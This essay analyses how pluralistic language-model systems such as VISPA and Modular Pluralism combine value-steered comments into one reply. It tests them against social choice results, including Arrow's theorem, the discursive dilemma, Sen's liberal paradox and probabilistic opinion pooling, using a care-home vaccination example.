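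To find out what the selection step contributes, Zheng and colleagues replaced the six selected values with six random ones, and in another run with the ten Schwartz values. Averaged over six composing models, the selected values cover 36.7 per cent, the Schwartz values 36.3 per cent and the random values 34.7 per cent. The plain models average 26.9 per cent. Random values thus deliver about four fifths of VISPA's gain, and with Qwen2.5-7B they do slightly better than the selected ones. (Selection makes more difference in the distributional mode.)

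One possible explanation is that the composing model writes much the same reply whichever values it receives. In the extreme case, the system would be a constant rule, which returns the same result for every profile. A constant rule satisfies independence and has no dictator, but it violates unanimity because its result stays the same even when every voter prefers another.

The comments do influence the reply. When Zheng and colleagues steered with random vectors instead of value directions, average coverage across five composing models fell from 35 to 20 per cent, below the 25 per cent the same models reach alone. But random vectors may spoil the text, so the result shows that bad comments harm the reply. It does not show whether a Security comment affects the reply differently from a Fairness comment.

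The comments may overlap. A model steered towards Security and one steered towards Benevolence may both mention frail residents, so almost any six values could bring up the same considerations. Or the averages may hide differences between the replies. If one reply covers the first half of the relevant values and another covers the second half, both score 50 per cent. A better test would keep the question and five comments fixed, reverse the sixth, and check whether the reply changes on the point in dispute.

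### Coverage of views that people hold

A list of relevant values also doesn't show what people think. According to Wu and Bodhwani, a claim of Overton pluralism needs evidence that people hold the views or find them defensible, and a persona invented by a model does not provide it. They found only four works on the Overton mode that specified an empirical human reference. *Modular Pluralism* met this criterion for the other two modes but not for the Overton mode.

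Several benchmarks from 2026 use human views as the standard:

- Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, ran a study with 1,208 people representative of the US population, 60 questions and eight language models. Their score measures how much of the set of human viewpoints a model's output represents. Models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1, and DeepSeek V3 did best.
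- *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) breaks real online discussions into separate claims. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) explains that the method then clusters these claims and asks a model which clusters a reply expresses. Coverage fell when the user revealed a belief.
- Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, grouped the sentences of human book reviews by content and checked which groups appeared in reviews by language models. Some models came close to covering the whole range when given suitable prompts, but rarer perspectives remained under-represented.

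These studies mostly concern single models, so they give a baseline for composed replies but do not show how VISPA or Ethos would score. The effect of the user's belief is still relevant to such systems, because if the composing model reads the user's message along with the comments, a user who calls vaccine mandates tyrannical might tilt the summary without being one of the voters.

A system can achieve high coverage without voters. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained a model of three billion parameters to list perspectives and then summarize them. The training reward grew with the share of reference perspectives the list matched and with how distinct its entries were. Each entry could match only one reference, so a vague one couldn't be rewarded for matching several. Average coverage on their test set rose from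 27 per cent, when the prompt explicitly requested many perspectives, to 47 per cent after training. The trained model also outperformed a modular system by 19 per cent in relative terms. It has no separate comments and thus no profile, so its coverage doesn't measure how fairly it aggregates views. The same caution applies to the coverage scores of systems that do have comments.

### The selector chooses the voters

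In VISPA the voters are values, and the relevance score decides which of them vote. If selection were uniform, each value would be among the six selected for 19 per cent of questions. In the Overton tests, Harmfulness appears for 66 per cent and commonsense morality for 53 per cent, while Ubuntu, a southern African ethic of shared humanity, appears for fewer than 1 per cent. Face, Karma, Honor and Spirituality make up 13 per cent of the pool but fill only 4.5 per cent of the places. Uneven selection is not necessarily a fault, since values differ in how often they are relevant, but a value added to the pool may never be selected.

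The names of the values can also mislead. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, about eating a mango with dirty hands, the Harmfulness comment argues for avoiding harm, while the comment for Toxicity, another of the six values, praises the act without considering the risk. Harmfulness here stands for the wish to prevent something bad and Toxicity for the bad thing itself, yet both comments count toward the reply.

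Another example is destroying an oil rig to save 100 babies from dying of cancer. Annotators had listed protection of life, environmental protection, property rights and the rule of law as relevant considerations. VISPA selected benevolence, justice, virtue ethics, harmfulness, utilitarianism and achievement. A justice comment could mention the owner's rights or the law, but none of the six voters focuses mainly on property or the environment. Changing the selector's settings could not have fixed this, because neither is in the pool it selects from.

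Benevolence, utilitarianism and virtue ethics may all support saving the babies for closely related reasons. Zheng and colleagues expect moral theories to overlap in this way and think the overlap helps coverage. In a vote, it would give one outlook three votes. In a summary, its effect depends on whether the model writing the summary detects the repetition.

*PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) tested that ability by asking language models to count the distinct opinions in passages that repeated some opinions in different words. The best of 12 models gave the right number for 36 per cent of passages, and people for 44 per cent. On the 47 passages that every model got wrong, 72 per cent of the answers were too high. A composing model with this tendency would present three versions of one argument as three arguments. The models tested included GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, and newer ones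 may do better.

Selection can also leave out one side of a famous dispute. For a question about redirecting a trolley so that it kills several people instead of one, VISPA selected utilitarianism but not deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules. Deontology is in the pool but appears for under 2 per cent of questions in the Overton tests. Combining the selected comments fairly cannot restore a view that the selector excluded.

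### Comments are not rankings

In these systems, the alternatives are all the replies the composing model could write, and the inputs are comments. Neither the comments nor a summary of them has to rank those replies, so Arrow's theorem does not apply. The system may still be unfair, but one has to find its faults by other means.

The theorem would be relevant if a developer collected a ranking of a mandate (M), weekly tests (T) and voluntary vaccination (V) for each value, then combined the rankings into one. It would also be relevant if the composing model inferred complete rankings from the comments and ordered the options itself.

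Even without a ranking, composed replies often favour some values over others. Zheng and colleagues consider it a strength of VISPA that its replies set priorities, whereas Ethos tends to list ethical frameworks side by side. In their sample reply on wearing masks during a pandemic, autonomy does not justify imposing risks on others without their consent, and a mask mandate is permissible if it is temporary, based on evidence and as unrestrictive as possible. A reader who asked for the range of reasonable views receives a verdict against one of them, with no stated rule for how the system reached it.

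### Unanimity for text

Some of Arrow's conditions have natural counterparts for text, even without rankings. The counterpart of unanimity is that if every comment supports a claim, the reply should support it too, or at least not contradict it. If the comments for Security, Fairness and Self-Direction all suggest that the care home offer free vaccinations during working hours, the reply should include that suggestion.

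The comments are sometimes unanimous. In another of VISPA's examples, about wearing a mask to protect others from a virus, all six support wearing one, but each gives a different reason. The composing model can then satisfy unanimity on the conclusion while leaving out five of the six reasons.

The closest evidence is a faithfulness test in *Modular Pluralism*, which used an entailment model to check whether each community's comment implied at least one sentence of the final reply. On average, 51.2 per cent of the comments did. The rate was 57.7 per cent for comments from the social media models and 44.7 per cent for those from the news models. The test showed no significant bias against the left, the centre or the right.

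This standard is lenient, since a detailed comment passes if it implies a single bland sentence in the reply. It still bears on unanimity, because if the reply had a sentence stating only a claim that all six comments shared, every comment would imply it and pass. When a comment fails, either the six had no claim in common or the reply did not state it plainly. The average alone does not show which happened more often.

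The same test found that 33.8 per cent of the sentences in the replies did not follow from any comment, so the composing model had added them itself. Its developers regard some additions as useful, because the model can supply perspectives that the communities lack. In voting theory, the composing model would count as an extra, unlisted voter that also writes up the result.

Unanimity is too weak a condition for the Overton mode because it covers only the claims that all the comments share, while the Overton mode requires the reply to include what each comment contributes. A reply on flu vaccination could keep every shared claim and still omit the objection that an adult may refuse an injection, because that objection appears only in the Self-Direction comment.

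*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) suggests that summaries represent isolated views less well. The researchers collected 300 written opinions on each of ten questions and had 18 language models summarize them. They also trained a small scoring model on 3,600 human assessments of summaries. For two of the questions, they gathered 1,000 opinions each and asked participants whether their view differed from most Americans'. On a scale from 0 to 1, the summaries represented participants who said yes less well than the others, by up to 0.08 for a question about tariffs and about 0.02 for one about AI.

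When the researchers instead used an algorithm to find opinions with unusual content, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. For groups chosen at random, the gap was at most 0.002, so group size does not explain the difference. The scoring model's scores agree only moderately with people's, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. Still, the gap was in the same direction under both definitions of a minority, even though the two groups had little overlap.

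A system with one comment per value has only six inputs, so the equivalent of a minority opinion is one comment that differs from the other five. It is an open question whether models that write the reply neglect such a comment as much as they neglect one opinion among hundreds.

### Anonymity and the order of comments

In voting theory, a rule is anonymous if swapping the voters' ballots leaves the result unchanged. The counterpart for a model composing a reply from several comments is that reordering the comments should not change the reply. Because the model words its answer differently on every run, a workable version requires only that the order not affect how likely the reply is to include any given claim.

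Models may not satisfy anonymity. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) treats language models' tendency to overlook the middle of long inputs as a fairness problem. A speaker's place in the debate could then affect whether the public hears about the speech. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* mentions order bias in its introduction, but its test of 18 models found that the order of opinions had no meaningful effect on the quality of summaries. This is good but incomplete evidence for anonymity, because an average score could miss cases where reordering helps one comment and harms another by the same amount.

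Anonymity forbids giving an opinion less weight because of who holds it or where it appears in the prompt. Giving less space to a minority does not violate anonymity. Majority voting, for example, is anonymous even though it ignores the losing side altogether.

Unequal treatment can also begin before the composing model receives the comments. In VISPA, Zheng and colleagues measured the fluency of comments for each value across several steering methods. Comments for Spirituality were on average twice as long as those for Truthfulness, and almost none were gibberish, compared with 12 per cent of the Truthfulness comments. Even a composing model that ignored the order of the comments could therefore represent Spirituality better than Truthfulness.

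### Stability when the system adds a value

Suppose a reply to the care-home question draws on comments from Security and Self-Direction, and the system then adds a comment from Fairness. The reply should change to report the new view. A reasonable stability condition is that the reply keeps every claim it took from the earlier comments unless the new comment gives a reason to drop or qualify it.

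This condition differs from independence of irrelevant alternatives, which holds the set of voters fixed. Pairwise majority voting satisfies independence, but its result can change when a voter is added. In the running example, Security and Self-Direction split evenly between M and V, and adding Fairness breaks the tie in favour of V.

Applied to text, independence requires the reply's comparison of a mandate with weekly tests to stay the same if the comments begin to discuss another policy, such as a cash bonus for vaccinated staff. This requirement may be too strict for prose, because a new policy can raise a consideration, such as cost, that also applies to the old ones.

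Length works against stability. A short reply cannot keep every claim as comments accumulate, so at some point a new comment has to displace an old one. The available evidence is about averages:

- In *Modular Pluralism*, a mixed pool of political and cultural community models raised ChatGPT's value coverage to 37.8 per cent, compared with 29.0 per cent for the political models alone.
- The ten Schwartz values in VISPA's tests covered no more than the six selected ones.
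- In the study of 18 models, the quality of summaries improved until the input reached about 100 opinions and then levelled off.

Adding comments can therefore increase a reply's coverage, up to a limit. These figures don't show whether the second reply kept the claims in the first, because total coverage can rise even when a new comment replaces an old one, as long as it adds more than it removes.

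Developers can avoid some of this uncertainty by using an algorithm to combine the comments, instead of the model that writes the reply. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) did this for film reviews in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*. One model turns each review into judgements on aspects such as plot and pacing. An algorithm then finds the set of judgements with the smallest overall distance from the individual reviews, and takes an average if several sets tie. A language model then puts the result into words. When the writing model did the combining itself, GPT-5 and Qwen-14B gave reasonable results, but smaller or differently trained models did much worse. When the algorithm did it, weaker models came close to stronger ones.

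One can also prove properties of an explicit rule. If the algorithm adds up the distances, and no constraint links one aspect to another, it amounts to a majority vote on each aspect. The order of the reviews cannot affect the merged judgements, and a unanimous judgement is always kept. The final wording can still misstate these judgements, but it is easy to check against them. However, the algorithm uses nothing from a review except its judgements on the chosen aspects. For the care-home question, someone would have to decide beforehand which claims about vaccination the comments can support or oppose, and the composing model would never receive any argument outside that list.

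## Giving a verdict when the values disagree about the reasons

The algorithm that Aghaebe and colleagues used for film reviews can settle each aspect by a separate majority vote because an opinion of the plot implies nothing about the pacing. But a reply that recommends a policy usually gives reasons, and accepting those reasons may commit a person to the recommendation. Judgment aggregation is the branch of social choice theory that studies such cases. Voters accept or reject claims instead of ranking alternatives, and the claims the group accepts must be logically consistent.

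### A majority for each reason but not for the verdict

In the care-home case, let p be the claim that vaccinating staff protects residents, q the claim that such protection would justify requiring staff to be vaccinated, and r the claim that the home should require it. Suppose all three values agree that r is true exactly when p and q are both true. A value accepts a claim if the response written for it asserts the claim.

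| Voter | p: protects residents | q: would justify compulsion | r: require vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | yes | yes | yes |
| Fairness | yes | no | no |
| Self-Direction | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The Fairness response might say that the vaccine works but that compulsion is unfair to some workers. The Self-Direction response might say that compulsion is acceptable to prevent serious harm to others, but that vaccinating staff may not prevent much of it. Each row is consistent except the last. A composing model that followed the majority on every claim would write that vaccinating staff protects residents, that such protection would justify compulsion, and that the home should not require vaccination.

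Legal scholars discovered this problem in courts and named it the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give the example of three judges who must hold a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. Two judges find a valid contract and two find a breach, but only one finds both. *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) describes a real US Supreme Court case, *Arizona v. Fulminante*, in which a new trial depended both on whether the defendant's confession was coerced and on whether it had affected the outcome.

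List and Pettit call the general problem a discursive dilemma. A group cannot always follow its members' judgments on every claim and also keep its own judgments rational. The problem can arise even when the claims come up at different times. In one of their examples, a party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. Likewise, a user could ask about p, q and r in three separate messages, and a system that consulted the values afresh each time would answer yes, yes and no.

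How often this happens is less clear. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) leaves open whether the paradox is a significant concern in practice. If each of three values had an independent, even chance of supporting p and of supporting q, the pattern in the table would arise in 6 of 64 equally likely cases, or about 9 per cent. But real judgments are not random, so the real rate could be higher or lower.

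### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit prove that the fault does not lie with majority voting alone. Suppose at least two voters judge an agenda, which is a set of claims and their negations. If the agenda contains two independent claims and their conjunction, as it does here with r as the conjunction, then no aggregation rule satisfies all of these conditions:

- Universal domain. The rule handles every combination of individual judgments, as long as each voter's judgments are rational in the sense defined under the last condition.
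- Anonymity. The rule treats all voters alike.
- Systematicity. The group's judgment on a claim depends only on which voters accept that claim, and it depends on them in the same way for every claim.
- Collective rationality. The group's judgments are complete (it accepts each claim or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts every claim on the agenda that follows from the claims it accepts).

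The table is enough to prove this for three voters. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that the group's judgment on a claim can depend only on how many voters accept it. Since p, q and not-r have two supporters each, the group must accept all three or none of them. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept r, and r implies p, which it has not accepted. For larger odd numbers, List and Pettit add voters in pairs, one accepting p, q and r and the other rejecting all three, which keeps the support for p, q and not-r equal. For even numbers, they construct a tie between r and not-r, so the group must accept both or neither.

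### Which sets of claims cause the problem

Systematicity is stronger than Arrow's independence condition because it also requires the same rule for every claim. Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, drop that requirement. Under their independence condition, the group's judgment on a claim depends only on the voters' judgments on that claim. They prove that if the claims on the agenda have strong enough logical links, the only rules that satisfy universal domain, collective rationality, independence and unanimity are dictatorships.

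Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties follows as a special case. A ranking of a mandate (M), weekly tests (T) and voluntary vaccination (V) is a set of judgments on claims such as "M is better than T". A majority cycle is an inconsistent set of majority judgments, since nobody can rationally hold that M is better than T, T better than V, and V better than M.

To be "strong enough", the agenda must meet two conditions. First, it must contain a set of three or more claims that are jointly inconsistent but become consistent if any one is removed, such as p, q and not-r. (In some such set, negating an even number of the claims must also make the set consistent, as negating p and q does here.) Second, the agenda must be path-connected, so that a chain of inferences leads from every claim to every other. Each inference may use further claims from the agenda, provided that those claims alone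 neither rule out its starting claim nor entail its conclusion.

The care-home claims are not path-connected. If the group accepts p and rejects r, it must reject q, but no combination of rejections forces it to accept anything. List and Pettit's theorem therefore applies to these claims, but the Arrow-type one does not. One rule that satisfies the weaker conditions is to accept p, q or r only if all the values accept it, and otherwise to assert its negation. This is always consistent, because all the values accept r exactly when all of them accept both p and q. But it is a poor way to write a reply, because in the table's example the reply would deny that vaccination protects residents when only one of the three values does not accept that claim.

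Some practical questions, such as how to rank three policies, do produce path-connected claims. *Judgment aggregation without full rationality* (Dietrich and List, 2006) analyses another, in which a group must decide which individuals belong to a category that has to include someone but not everyone. A care home faces the same kind of question if it has enough vaccine for some but not all of its three units. The third unit must get some if the other two get none, and none if the other two both get some. Rejecting some claims can therefore force the group to accept another, and every independent rule that respects unanimity has a dictator.

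Most claims in an ordinary free-text answer are more loosely linked. A reply may state that flu vaccination is effective, cheap and unpopular with staff, and each of these claims could be true or false whatever the others are. An odd number of voters can settle every claim by majority without contradiction if the agenda has no inconsistent set of three or more claims like the one described above. Adding a recommendation need not create such a set. A voter can accept that vaccination protects residents and that protection matters a great deal, yet oppose a mandate because other considerations outweigh both. The problem arises when the reply also includes a principle under which the reasons settle the verdict, so tightly argued replies are more prone to it than lists of considerations.

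The same difficulty can arise with numbers. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, imagine three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two. Each expert's figures are consistent. The median estimates are 106,000 euros per worker and 26 million workers, which imply a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, but the median estimate of GDP is 2,900 billion. The averages are also inconsistent, since they imply a GDP of 3,090 billion but the average estimate of GDP is about 3,016 billion. A composing model that merged several forecasts of infections, staffing and costs could produce the same inconsistency.

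### Voting on the premises or on the verdict

In List and Pettit's premise-driven approach, the voters judge only p and q, and the group accepts whatever follows. Both claims pass, so the reply recommends a mandate and gives reasons that support it. The approach gives up systematicity, because the group decides r by inference instead of by counting votes.

The drawback is that the reply recommends a mandate that two of the three values oppose. A reply written this way could even recommend something that all three oppose. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that the sacrifice is justified only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different premise, so nobody supports the sacrifice, but every premise has two votes. The same would happen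 in the care-home case if a mandate were justified only when no milder measure would be enough, and only the Security response rejected this added premise. All three values would then oppose the mandate, but a vote on the premises would still impose it.

Someone also has to decide which claims are the premises. A person who is confident that the mandate is wrong may reason backwards and conclude that protecting residents does not justify compulsion. List and Pettit acknowledge that what one person treats as a conclusion may be another's premise. A composing model can therefore choose the verdict by choosing the premises after it has read the responses.

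The conclusion-driven approach puts only r to a vote, and the reply advises against a mandate because the vote is two to one against it. But the two responses in the majority have different reasons. The Fairness response rejects q and the Self-Direction response rejects p, although a majority of the values accepts each of these claims.

Any consistent reply that takes a position on all three claims must overrule at least one majority. Three replies overrule only one, and each of them exactly matches the judgments of a different value (Security, Fairness or Self-Direction). Minimizing total distance, as the algorithm for film reviews does, gives a three-way tie here because each of these replies differs from the other two values' judgments in a total of four places.

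In this example, the composing model could remove the contradiction more simply by settling p from medical research. Whether vaccinating staff protects residents is a factual question, and a commitment to self-direction is not evidence about it. If p is true, the Self-Direction response, which accepts q, must also accept r, and the mandate wins by two to one. If p is false, all three values reject the mandate. Developers could therefore keep factual premises out of the vote, but the dilemma would remain if both premises were disputed moral claims.

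With an odd number of voters, the contradiction also disappears if the voters can be ordered so that, for every claim, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. List and Pettit call this unidimensional alignment. The majority judgments are then those of the middle voter, and so are consistent. No order of the three responses in the table meets this condition. If the Self-Direction response had rejected q as well as p, the order Security, Fairness, Self-Direction would meet it, and the majority would agree with Fairness on every claim.

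Discussion might bring the values' judgments into line, but the evidence from language models is discouraging:

- *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) reports 1,980 discussions among groups of five agents on 12 topics from citizens' assemblies. It used an index of whether participants who agree about the considerations also agree about the policies. The groups improved only slightly, and mostly on tractable questions instead of ethically contested ones.
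- *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) found that agents could agree on a conclusion after losing some of the facts that supported it. The majority position after discussion usually matched the answer that the underlying model gave on its own.

List and Pettit also consider giving one member the authority to decide the outcome when a paradox arises, perhaps with a right of appeal. A composing model with no rule for conflicts, as in VISPA's summarizing step, has this authority by default. Users cannot appeal its decision and may not notice that it made one.

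### Leaving disputed claims out

A composing model can give up completeness and leave out disputed claims. The strictest version includes only claims that every value supports. The resulting claims are always consistent, but in the care-home case this leaves nothing to say about p, q or r.

A lower threshold keeps more claims. List and Pettit state that a group never contradicts itself if it accepts only claims supported by more than (k − 1)/k of the voters, where k is the number of claims on the agenda, counting a claim and its negation as one. Fewer than 1/k of the voters reject any given accepted claim, and at most k claims are accepted, so at least one voter accepts them all. Since that voter is consistent, the accepted claims are too. With three claims and VISPA's six comments, a claim would need five supporters. With six or more claims, it would need all six.

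However, with a threshold of five, the reply could assert p and q without mentioning r if one value rejects p and another rejects q, because r would then have only four supporters. Readers would infer r anyway. Requiring deductive closure prevents this, but it eliminates nearly all the rules. Dietrich and List (2006) prove that, for agendas like this one, the only systematic rules that are deductively closed, work for every profile and preserve unanimous judgments are oligarchies. In an oligarchy, the group accepts exactly those claims that every member of some fixed set of voters accepts.

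If the rule must also treat voters alike, the oligarchy includes everyone, so the rule again asserts only what is unanimous. If the rule must decide every claim, the oligarchy is a single dictator. The result still holds when systematicity is weakened to independence, provided the agenda is path-connected, as it is for rankings. For rankings, the result closely resembles Gibbard's earlier theorem about oligarchies.

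A composing model could behave like an oligarchy without anyone planning it. If it asserted only what the Security and Fairness responses had in common, it would state that vaccination protects residents and omit the Self-Direction response's doubts. A Security response may never mention whether protection justifies compulsion, but such gaps don't solve the problem. Dietrich and List prove corresponding oligarchy results for voters who withhold some judgments.

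This approach also depends on the model recognizing a dispute. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested language models that judged claims against conflicting evidence. When the judges had three possible verdicts, a single judge took a side in 84 per cent of conflicting cases from one dataset, and a majority vote among three judges took a side in 89 per cent. Adding a fourth verdict reduced the panel's rate to 19 per cent. Treating a case as conflicting if any judge marked it so reduced the rate to 10 per cent. A rule that lets one dissenter block a claim may therefore work better than relying on a majority to notice the conflict.

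### Attributing each claim to its value

A composing model can also report disputed claims without asserting them. It might write that, on grounds of fairness, the home should not require staff to be vaccinated even though vaccination protects residents, and that, on grounds of security, it should. The table contains nine such attributed judgments, and all nine can be true together because, for example, "Security supports a mandate" does not contradict "Fairness opposes a mandate".

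The impossibility theorems concern rules that return the group's judgments on p, q and r. A fully attributed reply makes no group judgments, so its set of collective judgments is empty, which is consistent and deductively closed but not complete. The reply still tells the user what each value supports and why, unlike one that leaves out disputed claims. *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* distinguishes individuals' inferences from the group's. In an attributed reply, every inference from reasons to a verdict belongs to a single value, so the reply never has to draw a conclusion from one value's acceptance of p and another's acceptance of q. A developer can also check each attribution against the response it came from.

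Vaguer wording does not have the same effect. A composing model might write that vaccination "may" protect residents, but that is still the reply's own judgment. Nagai and Ono (2026), in *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, show that adding qualifiers does not always remove the impossibility. They study agendas built by repeatedly adding operators such as "necessarily" to a single statement, and interpret these over possible situations arranged in a ring. For some rings, any rule that respects unanimity and treats acceptance and rejection symmetrically is a dictatorship. Their operators express necessity and possibility, not attribution, so the result does not count against naming the value behind each claim.

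Attribution suits the Overton mode, but the care home's manager may then ask what to do. The home must either require vaccination or not, so listing the positions would not answer that. The composing model could take a majority vote on r alone and answer no. No theorem prevents this, because a single yes-or-no verdict has no other judgments to be consistent with.

List and Pettit's theorem applies again if the manager also wants the system's own reasons. The reply must include a position on p and q that fits its verdict, so the composing model has to overrule a majority on p, q or the verdict. If the model gives no common reasons and reports that two values oppose the mandate on different grounds, it has used the conclusion-driven approach. If the manager instead asks the model to rank the mandate, tests and voluntary vaccination, Arrow's theorem applies directly.

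### Experiments on language models

No published experiment appears to have given language models logically linked judgments like those in the table and checked whether the composed reply was consistent. The closest is *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026), which contains 2,400 workplace requests built from sources such as accident reports. In one, a chief pilot tells a pilot to fly passengers at night without the required training on that aircraft. Three specialist agents consider whether the request breaks a rule, hides a harm or needs higher approval. A final agent reads their judgments and decides whether to comply, refuse or refer it upwards.

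When the specialists disagreed, the final agent often sided with one against two, but models differed in which lone recommendations they followed. Mistral-Small-24B followed a lone recommendation to refer upwards 70 per cent of the time, and one to comply 0.2 per cent of the time. Llama-3.2-3B followed lone recommendations to comply 81 per cent of the time. Siding with a lone objector can be right, since even one broken rule may make compliance wrong. But in seven of the eight models, the final agent was only 1 to 17 percentage points more accurate in these disputes than a majority vote among the specialists. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The design also cannot produce a discursive dilemma, because each specialist judges only one consideration. A direct test would have every agent judge all the linked claims.

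*Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines reasons as well as answers. The method collects 12 chains of reasoning from four models and merges equivalent steps. It scores an answer by multiplying the share of chains that reach it by the average score of its best-supported set of premises. On questions in fields such as law, science and medicine, it was 69.4 per cent accurate, compared with 69.0 per cent for a majority vote on the answers. When that vote was tied, the method was right 8.6 percentage points more often than a random choice between the tied answers.

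Those questions have known right answers, so the results are weak evidence about conflicts between values, but the formula can still be applied to the care-home case. Suppose the Fairness and Self-Direction responses each cite only the premise they reject. The mandate then scores 1/3 × 2/3, because one value supports it on premises that two values accept. Opposition scores 2/3 × 1/3, because two values oppose the mandate for reasons that only one value accepts. The scores are equal, so the method breaks the tie by majority vote, which rejects the mandate.

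## Choosing or sampling one value's answer

A system can give the user one value's whole answer instead of combining the reasons and verdicts of several values. In the steerable mode the user names the value, and in the distributional mode a weighted lottery picks it. Each reply then comes from a single voter, so it is consistent if that voter is. Separate replies can still conflict when answers to different people affect each other or when one person asks twice.

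### Letting the user name the value

In the steerable mode of *Modular Pluralism*, the composing model reads the comments from all six community models, picks the one that best reflects the attribute the user asked for, and answers the question with only that comment for reference. VISPA does the same with comments steered towards values. For any given request this is a dictatorship, since the reply follows one voter regardless of the others, but the user chose the dictator and can choose another at any time.

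The available comments limit this choice, so someone who asks a pool of American political communities for a Buddhist view gets whichever comment comes closest. *Modular Pluralism* tested steering on US survey questions by asking the model to predict the most common answer among people with a stated attribute. ChatGPT was right 56.4 per cent of the time with the community comments and 53.1 per cent without them. Compared with the strongest alternative method, accuracy improved by 12.8 per cent for political party and 8.9 per cent across all attributes, a difference one would expect from a pool of political communities. On a broader benchmark with LLaMA2-13B as the composing model, Zheng and colleagues report accuracies of 34.5 per cent for Modular Pluralism, 37.7 for Ethos and 37.3 for VISPA.

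The survey test counts a model as faithful to a group if it gives the group's most common answer. A user who asks such a model for the Republican view therefore gets the view of the largest faction of Republicans, so the answer attributed to Republicans as a single "voter" is already the result of a plurality vote among them.

Letting the user decide is harmless if the answer affects only that user, because no common decision is needed. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) model this case in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*. Several companies with goals of their own offer AI advice, and each user's welfare depends only on that user's action and the state of the world. They assume that each company's goals are a sum of separate parts, one per user, and that each user's interests are a combination of the companies' parts for that user, with no negative weights.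 If companies can tailor their models to individuals, every equilibrium gives each user nearly as good an outcome as a perfectly aligned model that knew only what all the companies know. If each company must offer everyone the same model, some equilibria give users essentially no useful information, because a company may withhold facts from everyone to stop a few users from acting on them.

The assumption about welfare fails for flu vaccination in a care home, where one nurse's decision affects residents and colleagues.

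### Sen's liberal paradox

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that respect for private choices can conflict with unanimity. Suppose at least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of alternatives, such as two that differ only in that person's own affairs. Then any rule that respects both these rights and unanimous preferences will produce a cycle for some combinations of rankings.

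Suppose the care home has one spare dose of vaccine, which can go to Ana, Ben or nobody. Both are nurses, and each asks an assistant for advice based on the value they favour.

- Ana distrusts the vaccine and would like nobody to have it, but she would rather take the risk herself than let Ben take it. She ranks the outcomes nobody, Ana, Ben.
- Ben trusts the vaccine and wants someone to use it, preferably Ana, because she looks after the frailest residents. He ranks the outcomes Ana, Ben, nobody.

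Suppose each nurse decides between getting the dose herself or himself and nobody getting it. Ana's choice ranks nobody getting the dose above Ana getting it, and Ben's choice ranks Ben getting it above nobody getting it. Both nurses prefer Ana getting it to Ben getting it, so unanimity ranks Ana above Ben and completes a cycle. A steerable assistant would advise Ana to decline and Ben to accept, so Ben would get the dose although both nurses would rather Ana had it.

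The steerable mode protects both nurses' choices but gives up unanimity. A developer could remove the conflict by ignoring preferences about other people's lives, but this is hard to defend in a care home, where a nurse may want a colleague vaccinated to keep residents alive. The home's overall policy is also not a private matter. If the manager uses the steerable mode to get the Security answer and adopts it as policy, the manager has decided for everyone.

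### Averaging answers by population

In the distributional mode, the composing model reads the question with one comment at a time and gives a probability for each answer option. If d_i is the distribution it produces with the comment from community i, the final distribution is

d = Σ w_i d_i,

where the weights w_i add up to 1 and represent shares of the population. *Modular Pluralism* suggests the proportions of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents as an example. With invented numbers for the care-home question, the calculation looks like this:

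| Voter | Weight | M | T | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Fairness | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Self-Direction | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Weighted average | | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Real weights are harder to find for values than for parties, because people don't register as supporters of a value such as Security, and most people hold all three values to some degree.

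A theorem published by János Aczél and Carl Wagner in 1980 and by Kevin McConway in 1981 gives a strong argument for averaging (Dietrich and List, 2014, *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*). If there are at least three possible outcomes, weighted averages with the same weights for every event are the only rules that satisfy two conditions whatever distributions the voters have. Under eventwise independence, the group's probability for an event depends only on the voters' probabilities for that event. Under unanimity preservation, the group must adopt any distribution that all voters share.

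The proof is short. Let D_A be the function that turns the voters' probabilities for event A into the group's, and let A and B be events that cannot both happen, such as the answers M and T. Probabilities of such events add up, so

D_{A or B}(x + y) = D_A(x) + D_B(y),

where x and y are the lists of the voters' probabilities for A and B. If every voter gives B a probability of zero, unanimity and independence make the group do so as well, which leaves D_{A or B}(x) = D_A(x). The same argument with A and B exchanged gives D_{A or B}(y) = D_B(y). All events therefore share one function D, for which D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y). The only functions of this kind that stay between 0 and 1 are weighted sums, and the weights must add up to 1 because the group is certain when every voter is.

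A third outcome is essential because, if M and V were the only options, an odd number of voters could use the median probability for each, and the two medians would always add up to 1. In the table, the medians are 0.1 for M, 0.2 for T and 0.3 for V, which add up to only 0.6. Weights that vary between events can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 1, so a developer cannot simply give a medical community extra influence over some of the answers.

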